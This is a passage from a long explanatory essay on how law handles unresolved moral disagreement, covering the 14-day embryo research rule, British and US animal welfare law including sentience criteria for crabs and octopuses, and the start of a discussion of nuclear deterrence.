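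The streak mattered largely because an early embryo can split into identical twins, and once the streak has formed, it can no longer do so, except incompletely, as with conjoined twins. Before then nobody can say whether an embryo will become one human being, two or none, and if there is no definite individual yet, it is harder to claim that a scientist who destroys the embryo has killed one. Opponents reasonably reply that something able to split can still be a single individual, as a flatworm is before it is cut in half and grows into two.

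The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British advisory body, reports in *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025) that the committee also considered sentience. A 14-day-old embryo has no nervous system, so it cannot feel pain. The Council adds that the committee did not think an embryo suddenly acquires moral status on day 14.

A date is also easier to check than a stage of development. Embryos grow at different speeds, and someone has to examine an embryo to find the streak, but a laboratory's records show when it fertilized an egg. BioEdge quotes Warnock as saying that "everyone can count up to 14." She denied having chosen the number arbitrarily, and an American government board had arrived at the same limit in 1979.

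The committee made the limit part of a licensing system. Researchers would need a separate license for each project, and would have to show that the work was scientifically valid and could not be done without human embryos. The licensing body would include lay people with no financial interest in the research, and inspectors would visit laboratories. Anyone who kept an embryo alive and unfrozen for more than 14 days would commit a crime as well as breach the license.

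Parliament adopted this scheme in the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, which created a regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), to run it. Under the Act, researchers must stop when the streak appears or after 14 days, whichever comes first, and the maximum penalty is ten years in prison. Like the bedside tests for brain death, the limit is an operational criterion.

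### "The embryo did not count"

The committee asked how to treat the embryo and declined to ask what it is, but its majority still took a fairly bold position on the embryo's moral status. According to Warnock's own summary, the majority was saying that up to 14 days "the embryo did not count" and that destroying it was not morally significant.

Warnock also says that human embryos remained special because they were human, so scientists had to show a real need for them. But if destroying an embryo has no moral significance, it is unclear why a scientist should need a good reason to do it. The two claims fit together better if an embryo deserves respect because of what it means to other people, such as the couple who donated it. The Nuffield Council lists this among the views people hold, but Warnock doesn't state it explicitly.

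Three of the committee's 16 members wrote a formal dissent calling for a ban on embryo research. Four others accepted research on embryos left over from IVF but dissented from the recommendation to let scientists also create embryos for research. Only nine members therefore supported that recommendation.

The members who wanted a ban argued that an embryo is potentially a person, so the law must protect it as it protects actual persons. Warnock replied that an egg is potentially a person too. It needs a sperm just as an embryo in a dish needs a womb, and she saw no general duty to supply either. Many embryos also die naturally in early pregnancy, often without anyone knowing, and people don't necessarily mourn them. Her opponents answered that researchers create these embryos on purpose and then destroy them. Warnock said the motive was good, and conceded that the two sides had reached "a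 point of no reconciliation."

Her comparison with the egg is weaker than she suggests. A fertilized egg becomes something new, whereas an embryo in a womb just goes on developing, so an opponent can say that the embryo is already the organism that will later be an adult. Natural embryo loss doesn't prove much either, since high infant mortality in past centuries did not make it acceptable to kill infants. But potential doesn't usually bring rights in advance, as with a medical student, who is a potential doctor but may not prescribe drugs.

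Nobody on the committee wanted unregulated research, so it had to choose between limited research and none. A 14-day limit could not be a compromise with people who believe that a day-old embryo counts as much as a child, because to them it would still allow scientists to kill embryos up to that age. The dissenters did agree with the majority that there should be a regulator.

Warnock doubted that more philosophers would have helped. Peter Singer and Deane Wells had proposed that governments appoint ethical experts to committees like hers. She answered that people who know moral theory thoroughly would still disagree, and that nobody gives up beliefs about birth and family because an expert says so. A unanimous committee would also have been unrepresentative. She hoped only for a rule that everyone would consent to, "whatever their mental reservations."

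### From the report to the Act

Many people did not consent at first. The report had called the embryo's status "a matter of fundamental principle," and objectors took up the phrase. Hansard (1984), the official record of Parliament, includes a petition from more than 250 people in and around Margate that quotes it. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted by 238 to 66 for a bill by the MP Enoch Powell to ban any experimental use of IVF embryos. The bill ran out of parliamentary time, but the vote showed that the committee's opponents could win.

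Five years later, in a free vote on April 23, 1990, MPs went the other way and rejected an amendment that would have removed the permission for research from the government's bill. The Christian Institute's *Embryo Experiments 1990 vote*, a page from a campaign group, gives the result as 366 to 195. The figures most often cited are 364 to 193, probably because they leave out the two tellers on each side who count the votes. Hansard records that MPs were reminded that embryo research was already lawful, so even the permissive version of the bill added restrictions.

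Hammond-Browning draws on a history by the sociologist Michael Mulkay to explain the turnaround. Scientists presented a united front that gradually won over politicians and the public, while religious opposition fragmented. In this account, no one changed sides because philosophers had settled what an embryo is.

By Rawls's test, many opponents were accepting a truce, because they had tried to ban the research in 1985, when they had the votes. Other people could accept the limit on moral grounds of their own. The Nuffield Council explains that in Jewish thought 40 days is an important point in the embryo's development, and that many Islamic commentators place the arrival of the soul between 40 and 120 days. Some early research can be acceptable within both traditions. A prominent Christian position, by contrast, requires protection from conception.

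### Germany and the United States

Germany made the opposite choice in the same year. Its Embryo Protection Act treats a fertilized egg as an embryo from the moment the nuclei of egg and sperm fuse. The Act makes it a crime to use an embryo for any purpose other than its own preservation, so no limit in days is needed.

The ban put something close to the British dissenters' view into law, but German legislators still had to choose a cutoff. When laboratories abroad began to derive stem cells from embryos, the German parliament had to decide whether German scientists could use those cells. In 2002 it allowed them to import only cell lines that already existed on January 1 of that year, so that German demand could not lead anyone to destroy another embryo. In 2008, under pressure from scientists who complained that the old lines were poor, parliament moved the date to May 1, 2007.

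In the United States the argument has mostly been about federal funding. The 1979 board found that research on embryos up to 14 days old could be ethically acceptable. The government then let the board lapse, which blocked federal funding because every project needed the board's review. Since 1996 Congress has attached the Dickey-Wicker amendment to its annual spending bills. The amendment bars federal money for research in which scientists create or destroy human embryos. It does not restrict privately funded research, which is legal unless a state forbids it.

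The US ban on federal funding for research that destroys embryos spares taxpayers who think embryos are persons from paying for it, while scientists with private donors can continue. But no federal agency licenses the work, and no federal law imposes a 14-day limit, although American scientists have generally observed one as a professional rule. An embryo in a privately funded American laboratory can therefore have less legal protection than one in Britain, where the government permits the research and may fund it.

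### A limit that no one could reach

For about a quarter of a century, the British rule restricted scientists very little. When Parliament adopted it, nobody could keep a human embryo alive in a dish for more than five or six days. In 2016, teams at the University of Cambridge and Rockefeller University in New York reported that they had grown embryos for nearly two weeks and had ended the experiments because of the 14-day limit.

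The long calm before 2016 is therefore weak evidence that scientists accepted the 14-day limit for moral reasons. Warnock's bargain let them do their work as long as the state regulated it tightly. They had put up with licenses and inspections, but until 2016 the limit had not made them give up an experiment. In the 2024 speech *HFEA Chief Executive, Peter Thompson, on the special status of the embryo*, Thompson said that the bargain remained intact and widely supported.

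Some researchers now want to study embryos for another two weeks, until about day 28. From then on they can study tissue donated after miscarriages and abortions, but they have little access to embryos from the two weeks before, a period they call a "black box." Organs begin to form in this period, and studying it might help explain miscarriages, heart defects and conditions such as spina bifida.

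In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines are influential in many countries, stopped listing the growth of embryos past 14 days as a prohibited activity. It set no new limit, but called for public discussion and suggested that specialist reviewers could consider longer experiments case by case where the public and the law supported them.

In November 2024, the HFEA decided to recommend extending the limit in Britain. Its public statement does not give a new number of days, but Thompson said in a speech that the regulator saw good arguments for a maximum of 28. After day 14, each team would have to convince a license committee that it needed the extra time, and would generally have to keep embryos only as long as needed to answer its question. Thompson added that, since embryo research is lawful, it is ethical to get as much value as possible from "every precious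 embryo." Embryos for research are scarce. The Nuffield Council reports that the number donated after IVF in the UK fell from around 17,000 in 2004 to 675 in 2019.

### Whether the old reasons support a new limit

In 2021, Sophia McCully argued in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* for extending the limit to 28 days. According to BioEdge's summary, McCully reasoned that technology and knowledge had advanced over 40 years. McCully also argued that scientists need real embryos older than 14 days to check whether laboratory models of them are accurate, and found no persuasive ethical reason to refuse the extension.

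Bruce Blackshaw and Daniel Rodger replied in the same journal that McCully had not engaged with the Warnock committee's main reasons for a limit, which they think are still valid. They also questioned the benefits of research after day 14. Scientists have been able to study the second week of development only since 2016, they argued, and still have much to learn from it. They added that an embryo kept in a dish at a stage when it would normally be in a womb may develop differently. The HFEA considered the argument that work on the second week is unfinished but was not persuaded, because research after day 14 would answer different questions.

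Blackshaw and Rodger's complaint about the committee's reasons has some force. By day 28 an embryo can no longer become twins and has a simple beating heart. If the committee was right that being a definite individual matters, that counts against a 28-day limit, but the concern about pain does not, because the nervous system is still far too immature. Until 2016 nobody had to decide which of the two reasons mattered more, because both supported a limit of about 14 days or later. Supporters of the endangered species law faced the same difficulty with Sunstein's useless beetle.

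The regulator now gives a different reason for protecting embryos. Thompson says Warnock thought the embryo deserved protection because of its potential to become a person. Warnock herself rejected the argument that potential entitles an embryo to the same protection as a person. These positions are compatible, because potential might justify some protection but less than a person has. Potential does not help anyone choose between a 14-day and a 28-day limit, however, because an embryo in a research dish will not become a person under either limit.

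Some people worry less about extending the limit to 28 days than about later extensions. If Parliament moves the limit when scientists become able to reach it, they may expect Parliament to do so again. Supporters of an extension reply that a limit can give legislators a point at which to stop and review the research before deciding whether to allow more. Both sides could be right. Legislators can review a rule without regulation having failed, but even a short extension could reduce public trust if people had understood the old limit as a promise.

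Thompson cites evidence that most people support an extension, but support fell just short of a majority in the best-known poll. When YouGov asked 1,740 people about a 28-day limit in 2017, 48 percent were in favor, 19 percent wanted to keep the current limit, 10 percent wanted to ban embryo research altogether, and 23 percent didn't know. Participants in a longer public discussion in 2023 were generally open to a modest extension but worried about slippery slopes and misuse.

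### Models made from stem cells

Human stem cells can assemble into structures that resemble an early embryo, without fertilization. These are called stem-cell-based embryo models. In 2023 Jacob Hanna's group at the Weizmann Institute in Israel reported models that resembled a 14-day embryo after eight days of growth. The 14-day limit is measured from fertilization, so it is hard to apply to models that were never fertilized and that skip the earliest stages of development.

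The British Act does not explicitly regulate stem-cell-based embryo models, and Thompson calls its definition of an embryo vague and arguably inadequate. In 2024 Cambridge Reproduction, a university research network, and the Progress Educational Trust (PET), a charity, published a voluntary code of practice for the models. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics supports the code for now but wants Parliament to state that models and embryos are legally distinct, ban placing a model in a womb, and let regulators test forms of oversight on a small scale. PET's *Futureproofing ethical SCBEM innovation* reports that the Council also wants to stop anyone from developing models that can feel pain, if that ever becomes possible.

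Australia's law is broader. Its definition of an embryo includes an entity with a human genome that could develop as far as the primitive streak, however it began. The streak, which marks the point where British researchers must stop, therefore helps determine which research needs a license in Australia. In 2021 a team at Monash University made embryo models from reprogrammed skin cells, and the national licensing committee decided that the models counted as embryos under this definition. According to the Nuffield Council, that interpretation has effectively halted research on embryo models in Australia.

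To decide which country is right, people would have to say why embryos matter. If they matter because they come from fertilization, an embryo model never will. If they matter because they could become babies, a model matters only if it could too, and scientists could not ethically test that by putting one in a womb. If they matter because of certain physical features, a sufficiently detailed model might matter as much as an embryo does. Almost every embryo that the Warnock committee had to consider had all three properties, so the committee did not have to decide which one mattered. *What are the morally relevant features of stem-cell-based embryo models?* (Starr, 2026) introduces an ethical framework for the models by the biologist Naomi Moris and colleagues.

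### The Nuffield review

Changing the British limit would require a new law. In early 2025 the Nuffield Council began a review of the 14-day rule. The review is meant to set out the government's options without recommending one, and a large part of it is a public dialogue. By February 2026, 135 people had taken part in community conversations, including people from groups that medical research often overlooks.

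The Council then held a Citizens' Summit for more than 100 people, selected to reflect the UK population. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Citizens' Summit to explore public views on future of the '14-day rule'* (2026) describes six sessions totaling 25 hours. Participants explored imagined futures through fictional conversations. In one, available in the Council's *Public dialogue*, a father and daughter discuss their different views of embryo research and the role of their Christian faith. Participants were there to explore what keeping, changing or abolishing the limit would mean, rather than vote on it, according to the Council's *Reviewing the 14-day rule*.

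The only published hint of the outcome is in the minutes of an April meeting, the Council's *14-day rule for Human Embryo Research Public Dialogue Oversight Group Meeting 5* (2026). The organizers reported a "strong alignment in values and principles" between the community conversations and the Summit. This doesn't show what participants thought about the limit, because people who all respect embryos and hope to prevent miscarriages can still disagree about whether research should stop at day 14. Members of the oversight group advised that the report include the views of those who favored a lower limit or no limit.

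The Council planned to publish its findings in summer 2026, then postponed publication to the autumn. As of December 5, 2026, neither the final report nor the findings of the public dialogue had appeared.

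## Animal welfare law: protection by degrees without a theory of animal minds

The Warnock committee could take for granted that a two-week-old embryo feels nothing. People disagree about whether animals such as crabs and trout feel anything, and no scientist can observe this directly. Those who agree that a trout feels pain may still disagree about how much its pain counts. The philosopher Peter Singer holds that equal pains count equally, whoever has them. Others think human interests count for more because people can reason and plan their lives. Some believe it is wrong to use animals for food or experiments at all, however gently people treat them.

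Farming continues on a vast scale while questions about animal minds remain unresolved. People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, about nine-tenths of them chickens, according to figures from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Governments record fish and shrimp by weight, so researchers have to estimate their numbers. Alison Mood and colleagues put the number of farmed fish killed in 2019 at between 78 and 171 billion. Estimates for farmed crustaceans, mostly shrimp, run to several hundred billion a year. In the UK alone, farmers rear and slaughter about 1.1 billion meat chickens a year, according to the *Animal welfare strategy for England* (2025) from Defra, the government's environment and farming department.

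Legislators have protected animals without resolving questions about animal minds. They list the animals to be protected, ban causing them "unnecessary" suffering, and license people who can show a good enough reason to harm them.

### Which animals are on the list

British laws differ in which animals they cover. The Animal Sentience Committee, a group of experts who examine how government policy affects animals, compared these laws in January 2026 in *Welfare implications of legislative differences in the definition of 'animals'*. The table draws on that comparison.

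| British law | Hen | Trout | Octopus | Lobster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veterinary Surgeons Act 1966 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Animal Welfare Act 2006 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Farmed animal regulations 2007 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Slaughter regulations 2015 | Detailed rules | General duty | General duty | General duty |
| Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

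A locust counts as an animal in a zoo, because the zoo licensing law includes insects, but not on a farm. A scientist can injure a lobster in an experiment without a license, an ethical review or any training. The committee says the discrepancies can't be justified scientifically. Some are easier to understand historically, since Parliament passed each law for a different purpose. The 1966 Act, for example, was about who may practice as a vet.

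The US Animal Welfare Act sets standards for laboratories, but in 2002 Congress changed its definition of "animal" to exclude rats, mice and birds bred for research, which make up the great majority of the warm-blooded animals in American laboratories. The Act therefore protects a laboratory hamster but not a laboratory mouse, although nobody supposes that hamsters feel more. Laboratories had objected to the cost and paperwork of covering so many animals. Researchers with federal health funding must still follow a separate policy that covers all vertebrates, but private companies without such funding need not.

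British lists of protected animals have mostly grown. The government added the common octopus to the law on experiments in 1993, and the other cephalopods, such as squid and cuttlefish, in 2013. Decapod crustaceans (crabs, lobsters, shrimp and their relatives) were not covered until the Sentience Act of 2022. According to the official *Guidance on the Operation of ASPA*, the law on experiments also gives extra protection to primates, cats, dogs and horses, but not to pigs. This difference is easier to explain by people's fondness for dogs and horses than by evidence about what pigs feel.

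### "Unnecessary" suffering

The Animal Welfare Act 2006 makes it a crime to cause a protected animal unnecessary suffering. Courts ask whether the person could reasonably have avoided or reduced the suffering, whether the purpose was legitimate, and whether the suffering was proportionate to that purpose.

The idea is much older than the Act. In *Ford v Wiley* (1889), an English court considered the case of a farmer who had sawn the horns off adult cattle. This was very painful, but it made the cattle easier to keep together and raised their price. The judges held that it was cruelty, because a gain in convenience or profit did not make so much pain necessary. They did not ask whether raising cattle for beef was necessary.

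Courts still take the use of the animal as given and ask whether this much suffering was needed for it. So a farmer who thinks animals exist for human use and a vegan who thinks nobody should keep cows can both support prosecuting someone who starves a cow. This is a fairly pure example of what Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement, and it holds as long as nobody asks the court to rule on whether the use itself is acceptable.

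Some campaigners accept the standard but are unhappy with the results. In February 2026 a coalition of charities wrote to the government about The Animal Law Foundation's *The 20th Anniversary of the Animal Welfare Act 2006* (2026). They praised the Act as a landmark but told ministers it was time to "put animals back into" it.

### Weighing one experiment

The law on experiments is more explicit about the weighing. Under the *Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986*, researchers need a license for any procedure that may cause a protected animal at least as much pain, distress or lasting harm as the skilled insertion of a needle. Before granting a license, the government must assign each procedure to one of four classes.

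- **Non-recovery:** the animal is under general anesthetic throughout and never wakes up.
- **Mild:** brief, mild pain or distress, as from a blood sample.
- **Moderate:** brief but moderate pain, or mild pain that lasts. Surgery with good pain relief usually belongs here.
- **Severe:** severe pain, or moderate pain that lasts. Poisoning tests in which animals die are an example.

It must then decide whether the harm to the animals "is justified by the expected outcome," in the words of the Act, taking into account ethical considerations and the expected benefit to people, animals or the environment.

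Suppose a university team wants to know whether a new drug slows osteoarthritis, which wears away the cartilage in people's joints. The team plans to cut a ligament in one knee of each of 600 mice, so that the joint becomes unstable and wears down. Half the mice will get the drug. The researchers will kill the mice in batches over 12 weeks to examine the cartilage.

The university's ethical review body reads the application first, then a government inspector does. The inspector asks whether the team could do without mice, use fewer, or hurt them less. Researchers call these options replacement, reduction and refinement, or the 3Rs. The team still needs mice because cartilage cells in a dish cannot show whether a joint will wear out. But it can manage with 250 by scanning the same mice repeatedly instead of killing a batch at each stage. It also agrees to give painkillers after the operation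 and to immediately kill any mouse that stops using the leg.

The inspector now weighs a moderate procedure on 250 mice against the benefits. Osteoarthritis disables millions of people, and a drug that slowed it would be very valuable, but most drugs that work in mice fail in people. If the drug failed in mice, the experiment would still be useful if it kept an ineffective drug out of human trials. The team would probably get its license.

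Then suppose the team asks to leave out the painkillers, because they reduce inflammation and might hide the drug's effect. The mice could be in pain for weeks, which might make the procedure severe, while the benefit would be about the same. The inspector would want to know why the team couldn't use a painkiller that doesn't reduce inflammation. If the team had no good answer, the inspector would have reason to advise against the license. Once the work begins, the team must record how much the animals suffer, since this can differ from the forecast.

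Inspectors use a standard form, which the Home Office's *Harm Benefit Analysis* reproduces, but the Act does not specify how many mice it is acceptable to harm for an arthritis treatment. Two inspectors who disagree about how much a mouse matters could therefore both fill in the form correctly and reach different decisions. The bedside tests for brain death, by contrast, should give the same result whatever the doctor believes.

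The 3Rs are easier to apply, because nobody favors using 600 mice when 250 are enough, however much moral weight they give a mouse. The NC3Rs, the national center that promotes the 3Rs, recently reviewed the application form for the Home Office and drafted questions for a new project overview section (NC3Rs, 2026).

### Eight criteria for crabs and octopuses

In 2021 the government had a bill before Parliament to recognize animals as sentient, and had to decide whether to include any invertebrates. Defra commissioned a review of the evidence from a team led by Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics. Birch, Burn and colleagues (2021), in *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans*, drew on more than 300 studies and assessed each group of animals against eight criteria:

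1. It has nociceptors, which are nerve cells that respond to damage.
2. It has brain regions that integrate information from different sources.
3. Its nociceptors are connected to those regions.
4. Painkillers or local anesthetics change how it responds to injury.
5. It trades off a threat against a reward. Hermit crabs, for example, seem to weigh the strength of an electric shock against the quality of the shell they would have to leave.
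6. It protects itself from injury in flexible ways, for instance by guarding a wound.
7. It learns by association, and doesn't merely get used to a stimulus or become more sensitive to it.
8. When injured, it behaves in a way that shows it values painkillers.

No single criterion proves that an animal feels anything. An animal without feelings could easily have nociceptors, for example. So the team rated its confidence that each group of animals met each criterion, then counted the criteria rated with high confidence. Seven or more counted as "very strong" evidence of sentience, five or six as "strong" evidence, and three or four as "substantial" evidence.

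| Group | Criteria met with high or very high confidence | Evidence of sentience |
|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | 7 | Very strong |
| True crabs | 5 | Strong |
| Squid and cuttlefish | 4 | Substantial |
| Hermit crabs and relatives | 3 | Substantial |
| Lobsters and crayfish | 3 | Substantial |
| Spiny lobsters | 2 | Below the lowest grade |
| Caridean shrimp | 2 | Below the lowest grade |
| Penaeid shrimp | 1 | Below the lowest grade |
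| Nautiluses | 1 | Below the lowest grade |

The team nevertheless recommended that the law protect every cephalopod and every decapod. It explained that low scores reflected a lack of research, and it was never highly confident that a group failed a criterion. Besides, the law already protects all vertebrates based on close study of a few, such as laboratory rats.

That is reasonable, but it means the scores alone did not determine where the line went. Birch and his colleagues also had to judge how far to generalize from crabs to shrimp. That judgment matters a great deal because penaeid shrimp, which scored lowest among the decapods, include most farmed shrimp.

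Counting criteria also has a weakness, which the Cambridge psychologist Nicola Clayton raised in her otherwise admiring foreword to the review. Some criteria are more convincing than others, and some may be correlated. An animal whose responses change with painkillers may also be more likely to seek them out, so two of its points could partly reflect the same fact. *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework* (Fischer, Gottlieb and Schnell, 2025) defends the use of a threshold but suggests changes that would reduce the number of animals wrongly included.

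The government accepted the recommendation and added both groups to the bill. Birch's team had also recommended adding them to the Animal Welfare Act 2006, under which people can go to prison for cruelty. Ministers could do that by regulation, but had not as of late November 2026.

### What the Sentience Act requires

The *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022* requires the UK government to maintain an Animal Sentience Committee, which may examine any government policy and report on whether ministers have had "all due regard" to the ways it might harm animal welfare. A minister must then respond to Parliament within three months.

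Ministers do not have to follow the committee's advice or choose the policy that is better for animals. The Act creates no new crime, so a chef who boils a live lobster doesn't break it. The committee's recommendations must respect religious rites, cultural traditions and regional heritage. The European Union's treaty calls animals sentient beings and requires the EU and its members to pay full regard to their welfare when they make policy in areas such as farming and transport, but it contains a similar exception. Britain did not carry over the treaty's provision on animal sentience when it left the EU, as UFAW's *The UK has recognised Animal Sentience in Law* (2022) notes, and campaigners wanted a new Act partly for that reason.

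Parliament did this without saying how sentience arises or how much it matters. The Animal Sentience Committee says its remit excludes "the definition or philosophical meaning of animal sentience." It has reported on dangerous dogs, rented housing and online safety. According to ShootingUK's *Sentience committee backs deer culling policy* (2026), the committee found in November 2026 that Defra had paid due regard to welfare in its policies on deer and grey squirrels, even though deer are shot under those policies. It also wanted a review of how competent the people shooting the animals are.

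Jowitt (2022), in *Some Thoughts on the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022*, called the Act potentially far-reaching but its impact uncertain. Four years later its limits are clearer. When the committee criticized the mismatched definitions of "animal," it told Parliament in a covering letter that its opinion was not a formal report, so the government did not have to respond. On November 26, 2026, 126 academics and professionals wrote to ministers in support of the committee, in a letter reproduced in *Breaking News* (Veit, 2026). Ministers can add more invertebrates to the Act if both Houses of Parliament approve, but the signatories point out that no one has a standing duty to decide when the evidence for animals such as insects is good enough to consider adding them.

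### Boiling lobsters

The Act's clearest effect so far may have come through a different law. The slaughter regulations of 2015 require people to spare animals avoidable pain when killing them, and part of the regulations covers invertebrates. For years this had little effect on how lobsters were killed. *Live boiling of crustaceans ruled incompatible with welfare law* (Restaurant Online, 2025) reports that a campaigning foundation then argued to Defra that boiling them alive was already illegal, because less painful methods exist, and said it would go to court if necessary. In its December 2025 strategy, Defra promised guidance stating that live boiling "is not an acceptable killing method."

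This was the government's interpretation of an old rule. Newspapers called it a ban, but Parliament had passed no new law. The interpretation would have been harder to defend before 2022, because ministers could still say then that nobody knew whether lobsters felt pain. Once the government had recognized lobsters as sentient, it was much harder for it to deny that boiling them causes avoidable pain.

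Cooks and fishmongers also need to know what they may do instead. SAGB (2026), the shellfish industry's association, complained in January that the government had given no specific guidance on what the regulations required in practice. In November the Animal Welfare Committee (2026), which advises Defra, still listed its review of decapod treatment as a project to start later. The EU's main slaughter regulation covers only vertebrates, so each member state decides how people may kill lobsters.

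### Birch's proposal for precautions

Birch (2025) has since proposed, in *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, that when nobody can tell whether an animal is sentient, policymakers should ask instead whether it is a "sentience candidate." An animal is a candidate if there is a realistic possibility of sentience that would be irresponsible to ignore, and enough evidence to design precautions. Animals that fall short but might qualify after more research are "investigation priorities."

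By this standard, the Sentience Act's list is wrong. It leaves out adult insects, which Birch counts as sentience candidates in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), and includes penaeid shrimp, which he considers only an investigation priority.

Once an animal is a sentience candidate, Birch thinks it is negligent not to consider precautions. But he doesn't think experts should choose them, because deciding how much cost or risk is acceptable means choosing between values, and he sees no reason to believe anyone is an expert on that. He would leave the choice to citizens' panels, with scientists answering factual questions. A panel would put each proposal through four tests. A proposed ban on boiling lobsters without stunning them first illustrates how the tests work.

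- **Permissibility in principle:** could the measure ever be ethically acceptable? A ban on one cooking method violates nobody's basic rights, so it passes easily.
- **Adequacy:** does it reduce the risk of suffering to an acceptable level or, if nothing can, by as much as possible? Birch's 2021 team found that electrical stunning weakens a lobster's nervous response to boiling water without wholly abolishing it. The panel would have to decide whether that is enough.
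- **Reasonable necessity:** does it impose more cost than it needs to? Stunning machines are expensive for a small restaurant, but a trained cook can split a lobster quickly with a knife.
- **Consistency:** does it fit with how the law treats similar cases? British fish farmers have no specific duty to stun a trout before killing it, so a panel that protected lobsters would have to explain why trout should get less.

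Birch himself thinks the ban is proportionate. Nobody has yet given a panel like this real authority over animal policy. Participedia describes the nearest British example, an assembly of 44 randomly chosen people that the animal charity RSPCA funded in 2025.

In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026) object that human panels will favor humans. They imagine a panel that gives each species seats according to how likely it is to be sentient, how sentient it would be, and its population. The world has about 10<sup>19</sup> insects. If there is a 10 percent chance that each has a millionth of a human's sentience, together they count for as much as a trillion people and would get about a hundred seats for every human one. Such a panel might think it proportionate to demolish London for the sake of the insects that die there, though no panel of Londoners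 would.

One of the two critics is tempted to accept that humans deserve much less priority, while the other would rather give up any principle that implies this. Either way, they have found a gap in Birch's framework. He argues that value conflicts should be settled democratically, but that gives no reason to expect people to decide cautiously. A panel could consider every precaution carefully and then reject them all as too expensive. The critics concede that the obvious alternatives, such as leaving the decision to politicians or scientists, are unappealing too.

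The philosopher Farhan Lakhany objects on different grounds that Birch cannot meet his aim of guiding policy without taking sides about what consciousness is. Some theories hold that every living thing is conscious. If Birch gives these theories weight, plants become candidates for consciousness and his framework gives no guidance, but if he excludes them, he has taken a side. This seems right, but it damages a policy less than a theory. A government that wants to protect crabs before settling whether plants are conscious has to assume something about minds, and Birch's assumptions are at least open to inspection.

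### Better cages or no cages

Reformers can point to changes that affect very large numbers of animals. The EU banned bare battery cages for hens from 2012. In 2018 California's voters passed Proposition 12, which bans the sale in the state of eggs, pork or veal from animals kept in less than a minimum space, wherever the farm is. A breeding pig must have 24 square feet. Pork producers sued, but the US Supreme Court upheld the law in 2023. Defra plans to ban stunning pigs with carbon dioxide and to introduce humane slaughter rules for farmed fish, both subject to consultation.

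Progress is slow and sometimes goes backward. The EU still allows farmers to keep hens in larger cages with perches and nest boxes. After 1.4 million people petitioned against cages, the European Commission promised in 2021 to propose, by the end of 2023, a law phasing them out, but it missed that deadline. It consulted the public on new rules in 2025. In Britain, colony cages of this kind still supply just over a fifth of the eggs sold in their shells, and about 92 percent of indoor pig units use crates in which a sow cannot turn around. Britain banned the removal of claws from live crabs in 1986, but an EU regulation overrode the ban in 2000.

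Singer, who argued in *Animal Liberation* (1975) that most animal farming is a grave wrong, has supported reforms as steps toward ending it. The legal scholar Gary Francione thinks such reforms work against that goal. He argues that because the law treats animals as property, a court or ministry that weighs an animal's interests against its owner's will nearly always favor the owner. Reforms therefore pass mainly when they cost little, he argues, and they reassure people that eating animals is acceptable. *Boiling Lobsters Was Never The Problem*, an essay by the vegan newsletter HERBIVORE CLUB (2025), makes the same point about the promised guidance on lobsters, which "merely instructs us to kill them differently."

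Good evidence supports the part of this argument about cost. Defra wants to end carbon dioxide stunning now that its advisers have identified commercially feasible alternatives. Birch's team recommended banning the cruelest ways of killing crabs and lobsters where a more humane method was available. It found no way of killing squid and octopuses that was both humane and commercially viable on a large scale, so for them it recommended codes of practice and further research, which leave fishermen free to kill these animals as before.

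It is much harder to show that reforms keep animal farming going. The number of farmed animals has risen worldwide, but much of the growth has been in countries with weak welfare laws, where people are eating more meat because they are richer. Without any reforms, people would probably still be eating eggs, and the hens would still be in bare cages. Even if Francione is right that reform will never end animal farming, he could still be wrong to oppose reform, since the hens alive now have an interest in more space.

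### Who can object

People who rejected the rules on brain death and embryos could act on their objections. Jahi McMath's parents went to court and then moved her to New Jersey, and opponents of embryo research won a vote in the House of Commons. Animals cannot challenge the rules in these ways. A hen can struggle, and a crab can guard a wound, which scientists may count as evidence that it feels pain.

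This limits what the law's long survival can prove. Rawls's test for a genuine consensus applies to groups that could become more powerful, which animals cannot. Even a truce would give animals more protection than they have now, because each side in a truce knows that the other can harm it. If farmers, scientists and shoppers remain content with the law for another century, that will show only that the law suits them.

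Animals therefore depend on people to object on their behalf. In a survey that Defra cites, 85 percent of British adults agreed that people have a moral duty to safeguard animal welfare. But most of them also buy animal products, and Defra promises to take account of businesses and the cost of living. Each year the British egg industry kills 40 to 45 million male chicks within about a day and a half of hatching, because they will never lay eggs. Defra says it would like the industry to stop and will encourage it to do so.

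## Nuclear deterrence: a policy kept in force while its morality and legality stay undecided

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate with nuclear weapons. A handful of governments have made this threat for most of the time since 1945. Unlike the policies on brain death, embryos and animals, deterrence has no rule that sets out what people may do. There is still no generally accepted answer to whether governments may make the threat, or whether they could ever be right to carry it out.

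A nuclear threat deters only if the country making it could still retaliate after an attack. If one country could destroy all its rival's missiles by surprise, it would have little reason to fear the rival's threats, and in a crisis each side might hurry to strike first. Nuclear powers therefore hide some of their missiles on submarines. Britain has kept at least one nuclear-armed submarine on patrol at all times since 1969.

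When deterrence works, nobody fires a weapon and nobody dies. Many philosophers and theologians who object to it are concerned with what a government must be willing to do to make it work.

### Why a successful threat might still be wrong

The best-known objection has three premises:

1. Retaliating against an enemy's cities would be wrong. It would kill millions of people who had no say in the attack, and it would come too late to prevent the attack.
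2. It is wrong to intend to do something wrong, even if the intention is conditional.
3. A country cannot deter an attack with nuclear weapons unless it really intends to retaliate.

If all three are true, nuclear deterrence is wrong even if it succeeds forever.

The second premise is more plausible than it may look. *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (Kavka, 1978) gives the example of a man who intends to kill his neighbor if the neighbor insults him again. If the neighbor happens to stay polite, nobody gets hurt, but the man is nearly as bad as if he had been insulted and committed the murder.

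Kavka nevertheless thought that the principle could fail for deterrence. In what he called a special deterrent situation, a country probably has to really intend to retaliate against innocent people to prevent a terrible and unjust attack, and that intention would very likely prevent it. Retaliation would do about as much harm as the attack, or less. If the attack came anyway, the country would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

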